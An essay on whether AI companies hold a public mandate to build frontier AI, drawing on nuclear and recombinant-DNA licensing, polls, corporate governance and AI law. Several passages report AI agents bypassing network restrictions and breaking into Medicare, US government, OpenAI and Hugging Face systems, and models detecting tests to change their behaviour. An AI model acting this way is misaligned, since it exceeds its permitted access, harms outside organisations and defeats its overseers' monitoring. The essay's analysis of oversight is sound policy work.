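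Nobody has asked Congress to decide on frontier AI by a set date, after which silence would count as approval. Objecting is also difficult, because a bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and then survive a possible veto. A majority could therefore oppose the companies and still fail to pass anything. American courts are cautious about legislative silence for similar reasons. In 1990 the Supreme Court observed that a failure to legislate usually supports several equally plausible conclusions.

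Some builders and their investors also spend money to prevent Congress from regulating AI. They cannot then fairly cite the absence of a law as the public's permission to build. Not every builder opposes regulation, however. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, and Rogelberg counts 38 states that adopted transparency or safety measures that year. These votes make it hard to interpret the lack of a federal law as a sign that legislators are content, though they did not forbid anyone to build frontier AI.

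In any case, the argument applies only to legislatures that could have stopped the work. Kenya's parliament can ban a chatbot in Kenya but cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas, so its silence can't be read as permission. If Congress's silence does count as permission, Congress is permitting the work only on behalf of Americans.

### Hundreds of millions of users

By October 2025 about 800 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT every week, more than voted in India's 2024 general election, the largest in history. Each user decides alone, can compare rival products and can leave at any time, whereas an election happens every few years and lets a majority overrule a minority. If consent is what matters, AI companies seem to have more of it, and of a more personal kind, than any government.

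Customers have agreed to use a product, which tells us little about whether they want anyone to build its successors. Someone who would vote to stop the whole industry might still subscribe, because cancelling would leave them facing the same risk of extinction without the help at work. Paying $20 a month shows that the tool is worth at least that much to them. Many other people use AI because their employer chose it.

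Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly concludes from social media that being useful is different from being authorised. The platforms made it much easier for people to publish and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. People can use a service every day while disputing its owner's right to run it as it does.

The bigger difficulty is that the risk also falls on people who have not chosen the product. In a small example from June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Medicare covers nearly everyone in the country, including people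 who have never used ChatGPT. They could not have avoided the intrusion by declining to subscribe, and other people's subscriptions did not give consent for them.

### Power in many hands

Governments have done far more harm with nuclear technology than companies have. The American government bombed two cities, exposed the people of Rongelap to fallout, and avoided liability in court to people downwind of its Nevada nuclear tests. A company cannot draft or imprison anyone. Its customers can leave, a court can bankrupt it, and its rivals have reason to expose its failures. If only the state may build the most powerful AI, later governments will inherit it. *Liberty by Design* recommends designing institutions on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

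People who disagree about much else share this fear of concentrated power. Amodei has worried publicly that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. Altman rejected the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and share out its benefits, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, 2026). Duncan, a software engineer, warns in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) that a handful of companies may use fear of AI to lock everyone else out of it.

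Unlike the arguments from law, silence and sales, the argument from competition gives foreigners and non-users a reason of their own to accept private development. After the bombing of Hiroshima and the nuclear fallout on Rongelap, a Kenyan or a Marshall Islander might well feel safer with five competing American companies than with one American government project.

Dividing power among many builders protects people from tyranny, because each builder can do less harm on purpose, but it makes accidents more likely. The more builders there are, the greater the chance that at least one will wrongly judge a dangerous project safe, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Rivalry also leaves each builder less time to find mistakes. Anyone who fears both tyranny and accidents has to weigh the two risks, and the balance may differ between a technology that a dictator could exploit and one that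 nobody can control.

Leaving AI to private companies does not scatter power widely, since only a few of them can build the most capable models. Private ownership also does not keep those models out of the state's hands, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude has shown. And a government can have the power to forbid a project without the power to run it, as it does with new drugs. The history of state abuse is therefore a better argument against a new Manhattan Project than against requiring public permission.

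Even at its best, this argument rests on an estimate that the world will probably be safer if private companies build AI. It does not settle who may act on that estimate on everyone else's behalf.

### What the company heads say they would accept

In 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old, Altman told *The New Yorker* that it was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he were not involved himself, he would be asking why these people "get to decide what happens to me". OpenAI has not held such an election. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) uses the remark as an epigraph to *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

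Altman expressed a different attitude toward the public in an October 2026 interview with Politico, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (quoted in TechSpot, *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening*, 2026). He connected this with OpenAI's preference for lighter regulation. He would not trade AI's benefits for a guarantee against major hacks and scams, because he expects people to do far more good with AI than harm. The psychologist Gary Marcus took him to be telling the public to put up with the harm so that Altman could become rich and powerful.

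In the same interview Altman drew the line at catastrophes, among which he counted people badly losing control of AI, so it would be unfair to describe him as asking the public to accept extinction. He also accepts some oversight. Slashdot notes that he agreed with Amodei's call in September to slow the development of the most advanced models, and that OpenAI's lobbyists endorsed a House proposal to make leading companies host outside safety evaluators. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes Anthropic's reply that its own proposed rules would cover only frontier models.

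For hacks and scams, Altman's position is close to the usual defence of cars. Most victims survive, some can sue, and many also benefit from the technology. Austin (2026) still objects, in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, that nobody elected Altman to make this trade for everyone. With catastrophic risks, refusing to accept a risk does not make it go away. If there is a real chance of losing control of an AI system, a company that builds one imposes that chance on other people whatever its chief executive thinks, so somebody has to decide how small the chance must be.

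In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a constant theme of his essays was the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, compares this with his other statements. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he would not involve them yet because legislation is so slow. In September a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he might give it to the right combination of governments, then said he was unsure about "handing over" and preferred some kind of joint oversight, which would take years to arrange.

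Amodei's wish to involve several governments is more than an excuse for delay, because a group of democracies would represent many more of the people at risk than Washington does. But Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could exist as soon as next year. If Amodei is right about both timetables, the public would get a say only after the companies had made the most important decision.

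Amodei has called the development of AI an experiment, to which Anthropic is trying to add some guardrails. He probably meant only that nobody knows how it will turn out, but the word is unfortunate for a company without a mandate. Medical researchers normally need informed consent from the people they experiment on and approval from an ethics committee, however good their intentions.

### An entrepreneur with the first atomic bomb

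Lovely asks readers to imagine that an entrepreneur had developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having some say in whether and how to use them. Most people would find this intolerable, and Lovely implies that they are inconsistent if they tolerate the equivalent in AI.

The difference between a bomb as a weapon and Claude as a product explains only part of why people object to the entrepreneur. Suppose the entrepreneur had instead built a new kind of power station that would make electricity almost free, but had a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere when switched on. Few people would think the entrepreneur was entitled to switch it on without asking anyone.

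Now suppose the entrepreneur builds a bomb in 1942, with good evidence that Germany is close to having one, after the American government has refused to listen. Many people would excuse this, but they would still expect the entrepreneur to give the bomb to the government once it was willing to take it. In a partly similar case, Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, while he was a refugee in London, and two years later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had made the discovery on his own initiative but did not conclude that he should control its use.

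An emergency may excuse starting to build, then, but keeping control of the technology needs a further argument. Amodei argues that a single government might abuse it. The history of the bomb gives him some support, since Truman apparently misunderstood what the attack on Hiroshima would do. So Lovely's example doesn't show that the world would be safer if the entrepreneur handed the bomb over, but it does illustrate that hardly anyone thinks being the first to build something so dangerous gives a person the right to decide what happens to it.

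Lovely also argues that a democratic process would have to begin with whether to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, at all. He writes that nobody voted for this, "nor would they if given the chance". It's true that nobody voted for it, but how people would vote is a prediction, and it depends heavily on the question. Lovely asks Amodei whether any public would choose to build a technology designed to replace its own labour, and most people would probably say no to that. Many of the same people might say yes to a technology that could cure most cancers. An honest ballot would have to include both descriptions, which is a reason to have a long public debate first.

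### Torres on consent

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies unilaterally and without the people's consent, while professing respect for democracy. The complaint is more reasonable as a demand for collective consent, which Häggström wants elections to provide, because neither a company nor a government could obtain the consent of each person.

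A long tradition in political thought uses "tyrannical" for power that nobody can check, however kindly its holder behaves, so the word can apply even to companies that write essays about democracy and publish warnings about their own products. Philip Pettit calls living under such power domination, and the standard example is a slave with a gentle master. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) turns the idea into a test for AI governance, based on whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. People outside the United States who have never dealt with Anthropic or OpenAI almost certainly cannot do this at present.

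*Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, asks when the rest of the world consented to AI and argues that there is a compelling need for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. A worldwide vote would at least include the people affected, but it could not protect those who lost it.

Some critics distrust the warnings as well as the companies. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people who talk most about the danger are the ones building the technology, and calls this "politics masked as predictions". When Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used its model, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening legislators into restricting its competitors. This criticism weakens the demand for a mandate. If the founders are exaggerating, the risk they impose is closer to that of an ordinary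 business and they need less public authority than Torres thinks, although they also lose their main reason for being the ones to build the technology.

### A thousand Americans and Claude's principles

Companies have created several things that look like public involvement. The most direct was a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose principles for a language model. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's own.

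*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri's critique that found Anthropic's constitution serious but not legitimate, reports that the two sets of principles overlapped by roughly 50%, and that the public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri takes this as proof that public participation is feasible and changes the outcome. Yet the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 does not mention the exercise.

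Lovely compares such exercises to "market research", because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. The comparison is fair about who holds the power, but it undersells the method. A representative group that studied the evidence for some weeks could form part of a real mandate, as Cremer and Kemp suggest, if somebody had to act on its conclusions. Anthropic's exercise imposed no such obligation. It also asked only how a model should behave, so a participant who wanted nobody to build the model could not make that objection count. Every participant was American, although people in dozens of countries use Claude.

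Abiri argues that legitimacy requires democratic authorisation, meaning that people had the power to decide. Transparency means that a company tells people what it has decided and why, which it can do even if nobody gave it the right to decide. A possible defence of Anthropic is that somebody has to decide what Claude should value, and that the company at least decides thoughtfully. Abiri answers that this defence confuses transparency with legitimacy.

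Transparency still matters a lot under the mandate thesis. Citizens cannot approve or reject something they have never heard of, which is why the Manhattan Project did so badly on that condition. An AI company that publishes its intentions and failures gives opponents something to campaign on. This disclosure makes a mandate possible, but the company still needs to get one from the public.

### Trusts, boards and outside assessors

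A company can also try to limit its own leaders. In 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose most of its directors. Having no stake gives them less reason than investors to underestimate a danger. But nobody outside the company has a vote at any stage. Anthropic chose the first trustees, they choose their successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

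OpenAI's nonprofit board had a formal duty to humanity rather than to investors, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. People still dispute whether the dismissal was right, but the episode suggests that a board's legal power to overrule a popular chief executive can be much greater than its practical power. If the board had won, a few people the public had not chosen would have made the decisions instead of Altman.

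Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's platforms and publishes its reasons, much as a court does. Procedures like these can make decisions less arbitrary. Abiri argues that they help to justify how a company uses its power, but not its having that power in the first place.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" there in the sociologists' sense, meaning that most people subject to a power believe its holder exercises it rightfully. This definition is open to Simmons's objection that a company could create the belief through good publicity. But Abiri's remedies would not depend on publicity alone. They include making the rules in institutions that people already recognise as public, giving reasons that ordinary people can follow, and guaranteeing impartial review. These remedies would come close to meeting several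 of the conditions for a mandate if they applied to the decision to build as well as to a model's behaviour.

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff. There is good evidence that outsiders find things companies miss. Görgen recounts that OpenAI did not notice that its agents had reached websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions.

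Assessors can therefore make a builder's risk estimate much more trustworthy, though Rost cautions that even full access may not reveal everything, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. But measuring a 2% chance of disaster does not give an assessor the authority to accept that risk for other people, and the builder lacks that authority too.

### The White House accord

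On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

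1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any risk that it will hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

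Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

A moral promise has some value because the six companies made it publicly, and any that breaks it will face embarrassing questions. But companies had made such promises before. Fifteen gave voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments cornerstones of responsible innovation. Abiri doubts that voluntary principles last once they become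 inconvenient, and cites advertising as an example. Altman called it a last resort for OpenAI in 2024, and the company announced personalised advertisements in January 2026.

Unlike a company's own constitution, the accord has the signature of an elected president. Roosevelt's approval of the bomb also consisted of a few informal words on a letter. If those words were enough to commission the Manhattan Project, it is reasonable to ask why Trump's signature should not be enough to commission the AI companies. Trump also gave his approval more publicly than Roosevelt did, in front of reporters and five weeks before congressional elections in which voters could respond to it.

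Roosevelt ordered a particular project, received reports on it and could have cancelled it at any time, whereas Trump endorsed safety practices for projects that companies had started on their own. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The accord therefore gives the president no new way to stop a model that the auditors consider dangerous. Görgen also notes that other countries were not represented, although Australia's health system was among the victims of the incidents that led to the accord.

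Austin also considers the government's side of the process undemocratic, because current policy is what the administration has chosen to permit, without a decision by Congress or a public vote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body, modelled on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI companies' version would have no such supervisor unless Congress created one, which would be a step towards binding regulation.

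### What opinion polls can show

In October 2026 Austin cited two recent polls to argue that the public wants something else. In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

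These large majorities weaken the argument from legislative silence. If Congress has done nothing while most Americans tell pollsters they want it to act, its inaction is poor evidence that the public approves.

The wording matters, though. The *Journal*'s question about a pause covered both AI development and data centres, so people who only wanted to keep a data centre out of their town had a reason to say yes. It also mentioned the purpose of the pause, which makes agreeing more attractive. Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, but a mild one. A version that mentioned delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead might have got less support, and one that mentioned a 10% chance of extinction might have got more. More people favoured a pause than immediate regulation, which is a little odd, since a lasting pause would probably require regulation. Perhaps many of those who favoured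 a pause had not thought about how it would work.

A poll lacks the procedure that a mandate requires, through no fault of the respondents. A pollster asks for an opinion on the spot, and respondents do not have to study the subject, listen to opponents or live with the result. A poll is also not binding, so no company has to stop because 63% of a sample would like it to.

By the same reasoning, if 63% had told the *Journal* that they wanted AI development to go faster, Anthropic and OpenAI would still have lacked a mandate, just as the 85% who approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945 did not authorise them. Critics who accept the mandate thesis don't strictly need the polls, because they put the burden on the builder to show that it has the public's authority. The polls are more useful against a company that claims public support, though they cover only Americans, who are about 4%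 of the people at risk.

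## Licensing: public permission for a project the state does not build

A builder can get public authority without working for the government. A drug company chooses which medicines to develop and pays to develop them, but it can't sell one until a regulator approves it. That approval is a statutory licence, a legal permit that a public body grants on stated conditions and can withdraw. The project is still a private initiative, but the regulator rather than the builder decides how much risk the public should bear.

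Governments have used licensing even for technologies that might cause a catastrophe. Private companies in the United States have needed a federal licence to run nuclear reactors since the 1950s, and in the 1970s one American city licensed experiments that some biologists thought might start an epidemic.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to postpone some of these experiments because they might be hazardous. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued safety guidelines. The guidelines graded laboratories by their level of containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous, and called for strains of bacteria and viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

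Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, notes that the university advertised a public meeting about the building work in a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the plan on safety grounds. After another newspaper reported the dispute, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called public hearings for June and July 1976.

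The council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of the research. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Vellucci later asked for another 90 days and got 30. The Economist's *One city's concern* puts the total delay at seven months.

The council also wanted a review board. In August 1976 Cambridge's city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists. The question had reached the city only because scientists disagreed about it, and those who wanted to do the experiments had an interest in the answer.

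Sullivan instead appointed residents, including a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, two former councillors, one of whom had also been mayor, and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist aligned with Science for the People. Sullivan's numbered list had nine entries, but later accounts give seven or eight members. Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site, reports that none had any experience of biological research. It also reports that the board met twice a week for four months, which would be about 35 meetings, and heard arguments from both sides as a jury would.

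Board members required the research to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". In December they agreed unanimously that it could go ahead if the laboratories followed the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. They left aside what they called the philosophical issues of genetic engineering, but insisted that scientists should not weigh the risks and benefits alone. They thought their independence had helped, because they had never worried about universities losing grants or researchers.

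The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed by nine votes to none on 7 February. Its main conditions were:

- All laboratories in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for the work.
- P3 experiments had to use host organisms that the NIH had certified to a specified level of biological containment.
- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train their staff, check whether the organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
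- Each institution's safety committee had to include an outside member of the community, with the city's approval.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory.
- Nobody could carry out experiments that needed stricter containment than this, which ruled out P4 work.

Time's *Doomsday* described these rules as only slightly stricter than the federal guidelines. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that they prevented him from doing work the NIH allowed. Both may have been right, since even a few additional banned experiments would matter a great deal to the scientists who wanted to do them.

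Cambridge's council allowed the research even though the mayor was hostile to Harvard and the public was frightened. This is one case against the worry, held by defenders of private initiative, that officials who have to give permission will usually refuse it. The research has caused no known public health crisis since. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, and Scheffler argues that the rules helped attract them. When the Swiss company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge partly because the dispute there was settled, while neighbouring towns might still impose any kind of rules. Another company tried Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after 200 worried residents came to discuss its plans.

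### How a reactor licence works

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on American reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own and run them, but only with a licence. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs permission twice:

1. The company applies for a construction permit and submits an analysis of how the plant could fail.
2. The regulator's staff examine the analysis, and a separate committee of experts reviews it.
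3. The regulator holds a public hearing, in which people with a stake in the outcome can challenge the application.
4. Once the plant is nearly finished, the company applies for an operating licence. It cannot load the fuel until it has one.
5. The licence sets conditions, such as how long the reactor may run with a broken backup pump, and inspectors check that the company meets them.

The regulator can later change the conditions, or suspend or revoke the licence. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

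Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but left the regulator, at first the Atomic Energy Commission and from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to decide what that meant. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how officials long judged plants by making pessimistic assumptions and requiring several layers of protection. They did not directly ask how safe was safe enough, and before 1975 they had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its aims. The agency adopted numerical goals in 1986, after workshops, public comments and a two-year trial.

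According to the best-known goal, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of the plant. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year at the time, so the limit is:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

If 2,000 people lived within a mile of a plant that only just met this goal, reactor accidents would kill an average of one of them every thousand years. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer within ten miles to 0.1% of the risk from other causes.

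People in the industry had proposed looser limits. One trade body suggested one death per 100,000 people per year, about four times the two official limits combined. Chauncey Starr, of the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper bound of one in 10,000, though he also wanted designers to aim for one in 100 million. Starr thought companies would often demand more safety than the public did, because an accident would destroy an expensive plant. But he conceded the government had to require measures that protect the neighbours but not the plant, such as a containment building or a remote site. An AI company similarly has a commercial reason to make its product reliable, but less reason to pay for precautions that mainly benefit people who will never use it.

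The NRC uses the 0.1% figure mainly to judge whether its own regulations are strict enough, and it cannot grant or refuse a licence based on that figure alone.

### What the builder no longer decides

Under the estimate thesis, a builder calculates the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and goes ahead. A builder who needs a licence still does the calculation, but has to defend it to someone who can refuse permission. If the first atomic test had needed a licence, Bethe would have had to convince people outside the project that the atmosphere could not ignite. He would probably have succeeded, since he was right, and everyone else would not have had to rely on the builders to check their own work.

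A licensed builder also has to keep meeting the licence's conditions, and the regulator can add new ones as it learns more. This matters because an estimate that was reasonable at the start can go out of date while the project continues, as the 1942 fear of a German bomb did.

Congress created the nuclear regulator and can abolish it, so the public keeps final control even though voters do not approve each reactor. In that respect, the arrangement resembles the delegation that Dahl thought compatible with democracy. But the regulator decides only whether a particular plant is safe enough, because Congress had already decided that the country would have private nuclear power. The Cambridge board likewise left the wider question of genetic engineering to others. An AI regulator could judge whether a model was safe enough to release, but a legislature would first have to decide whether anyone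 should be trying to build superintelligence.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly over the decade, that is at least about 1% a year, or 20,000 times the risk that the reactor standard allows for a reactor's neighbours.

Even the reactor limit would be too lax for extinction risks, because it limits each person's risk and ignores how many people would die together. An annual chance of 5 in 10 million of killing all eight billion people amounts to 4,000 expected deaths a year. Kent's proposed bound for particle colliders was 500 million times stricter. The reactor regulator's expert advisers had suggested weighting accidents that kill many people at once more heavily, but the regulator left this out of its numerical goals.

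### Capture, borders and the builder's data

A regulator can end up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear energy. It also ran the Nevada tests and told nearby residents not to worry about the fallout. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety as its only mission.

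Cambridge's system weakened more quietly. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and by the following spring the committee that enforced it had lost too many members to function. The repeal came to light only when Biogen asked about the rules in 1980. The company then helped the city rewrite them. Scheffler reports that Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees but refused to have its permit reviewed every year, because it didn't want to spend millions on a site the city might later close. The council settled for an annual inspection. Vellucci cast the only vote against the new rules in 1981. A year later he privately told the head of another biotechnology company that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but still wanted the firm in Cambridge for its taxes and jobs.

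Biogen's influence wasn't obviously harmful, since the city gained protections that had not existed for commercial work. Residents spoke up at the 1980 hearings, where a former member of the review board said she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". But when Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. The public's interest may fade while a company still has reason to negotiate with its regulator.

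Regulators can also be too cautious. No company received permission to start building a new power reactor in the United States between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of this, but critics also blame slow and unpredictable regulation. The delay may have led to more deaths from coal pollution. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a large coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for roughly every year of electricity it produced.

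A licence is also valid only within the licensing body's territory. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, feared that Cambridge's rules would delay his work and did some crucial experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory instead. During the original dispute, the head of Harvard's biohazards committee tried to calm residents by asking why people were talking only about Cambridge, since an escaped organism could spread around the world. He had inadvertently identified a limit to the city's authority, because its nine councillors could accept danger only on behalf of the people of Cambridge, and a pandemic could also reach Brazil. An American licence for a technology that might kill everyone would have the same defect on a larger scale, since it could not give permission on behalf of people in other countries.

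Finally, regulators depend on what builders tell them. A risk of 5 in 10 million per year is too small to check by waiting for accidents, so engineers have to calculate it from models of the plant. The NRC's advisers warned in 1987 that incomplete analysis and gaps in the physics limited all such figures. If everyone who understands a project works for the company building it, the regulator may not know what to ask. The Cambridge board had an advantage because biologists at Harvard and MIT testified against their own colleagues.

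### The law on frontier AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to licensing among the laws now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

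The EU AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so it reaches further than a city ordinance could. But a company does not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. If the Commission orders a model off the European market, the company can still run it in Texas. The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, which could leave a large gap if a dangerous model escapes during testing.

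No US federal statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed what Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, classes as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. California's law also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of a model. These state laws help the public find out about dangers, but they don't make a company wait for approval.

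In the same essay, published in June 2026, Amodei argues that transparency is no longer enough. He wants a regulator for frontier AI similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

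This is a substantial concession from the head of an AI company, who would no longer have the final say on whether his own model was safe enough to release. Amodei also, reasonably, wants safeguards against political favouritism. Massachusetts's highest court once ruled that a town's health authorities did not have to give reasons for a regulation that banned a company's work with toxic chemicals. A president with that much discretion over AI could use it to punish a company for its politics.

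But Amodei does not say how much risk is unacceptable. Congress left "adequate protection" just as vague in 1954, and the nuclear regulator took 32 years to attach numbers to its safety goals. Amodei expects extremely powerful AI to arrive in far less time.

The FAA is an awkward model for licensing dangerous technology. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully tell the agency how a new flight-control system worked. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the rest in March 2019. The FAA could still withdraw its approval and require changes because the damage was limited to two planes, but a regulator could not correct its mistake after a disaster that killed everyone.

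### Permission to release or permission to build

Amodei's proposal would let the government stop a company from releasing a model, but the company might already have caused the danger by then. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

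A permit for release would not have prevented any of this, because it happened during training and testing. Amodei's other proposals would help somewhat, since companies would have to report such incidents and protect their models from theft. But if the greatest danger is that a company loses control of a model while developing it, the government needs to be able to intervene earlier.

Reactor licensing requires one permit to build the plant and another to run it. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a very large training run, and again before the company let the finished model work on its own systems. One objection is that nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so the regulator would have little to examine. Cambridge could not be sure what a new organism would do either, so the city regulated containment and refused permission for experiments that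 needed more containment than it would accept. An AI regulator could likewise set rules for how securely a company must isolate a model before training it, and forbid training runs that nobody knows how to contain.

This would give the government much more control over research than Amodei proposes. It would also slow down harmless projects, because the regulator would have to judge them before knowing they were harmless. Both drawbacks seem acceptable when the risk is extinction, but only if the regulator can identify the few projects that might carry that risk and leave the rest alone.

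### Ball's case for private governance

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a single government regulator would be too slow for this job. A rule for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power soon covers ordinary models, because the frontier keeps moving. Such a rule can also miss dangerous models. Ball points out that many thresholds failed to capture the first "reasoning" models, whose makers had improved them with extra training after the main run. Companies also now change their models almost every week, so it is unclear which version a regulator would be approving.

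He would have the government authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and certify the AI companies that meet them. These bodies would compete under government supervision and could try different rules. Companies could choose whether to join. In return, a certified company would gain protection from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. No expert knows yet how best to regulate AI, so there is a good case for trying several approaches at once instead of letting one agency impose its mistakes on everybody.

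Ball also wants the certifiers to examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. His plan therefore covers more than a permit for release would. Such an examination might have led someone to ask about OpenAI's unexplained network traffic in May.

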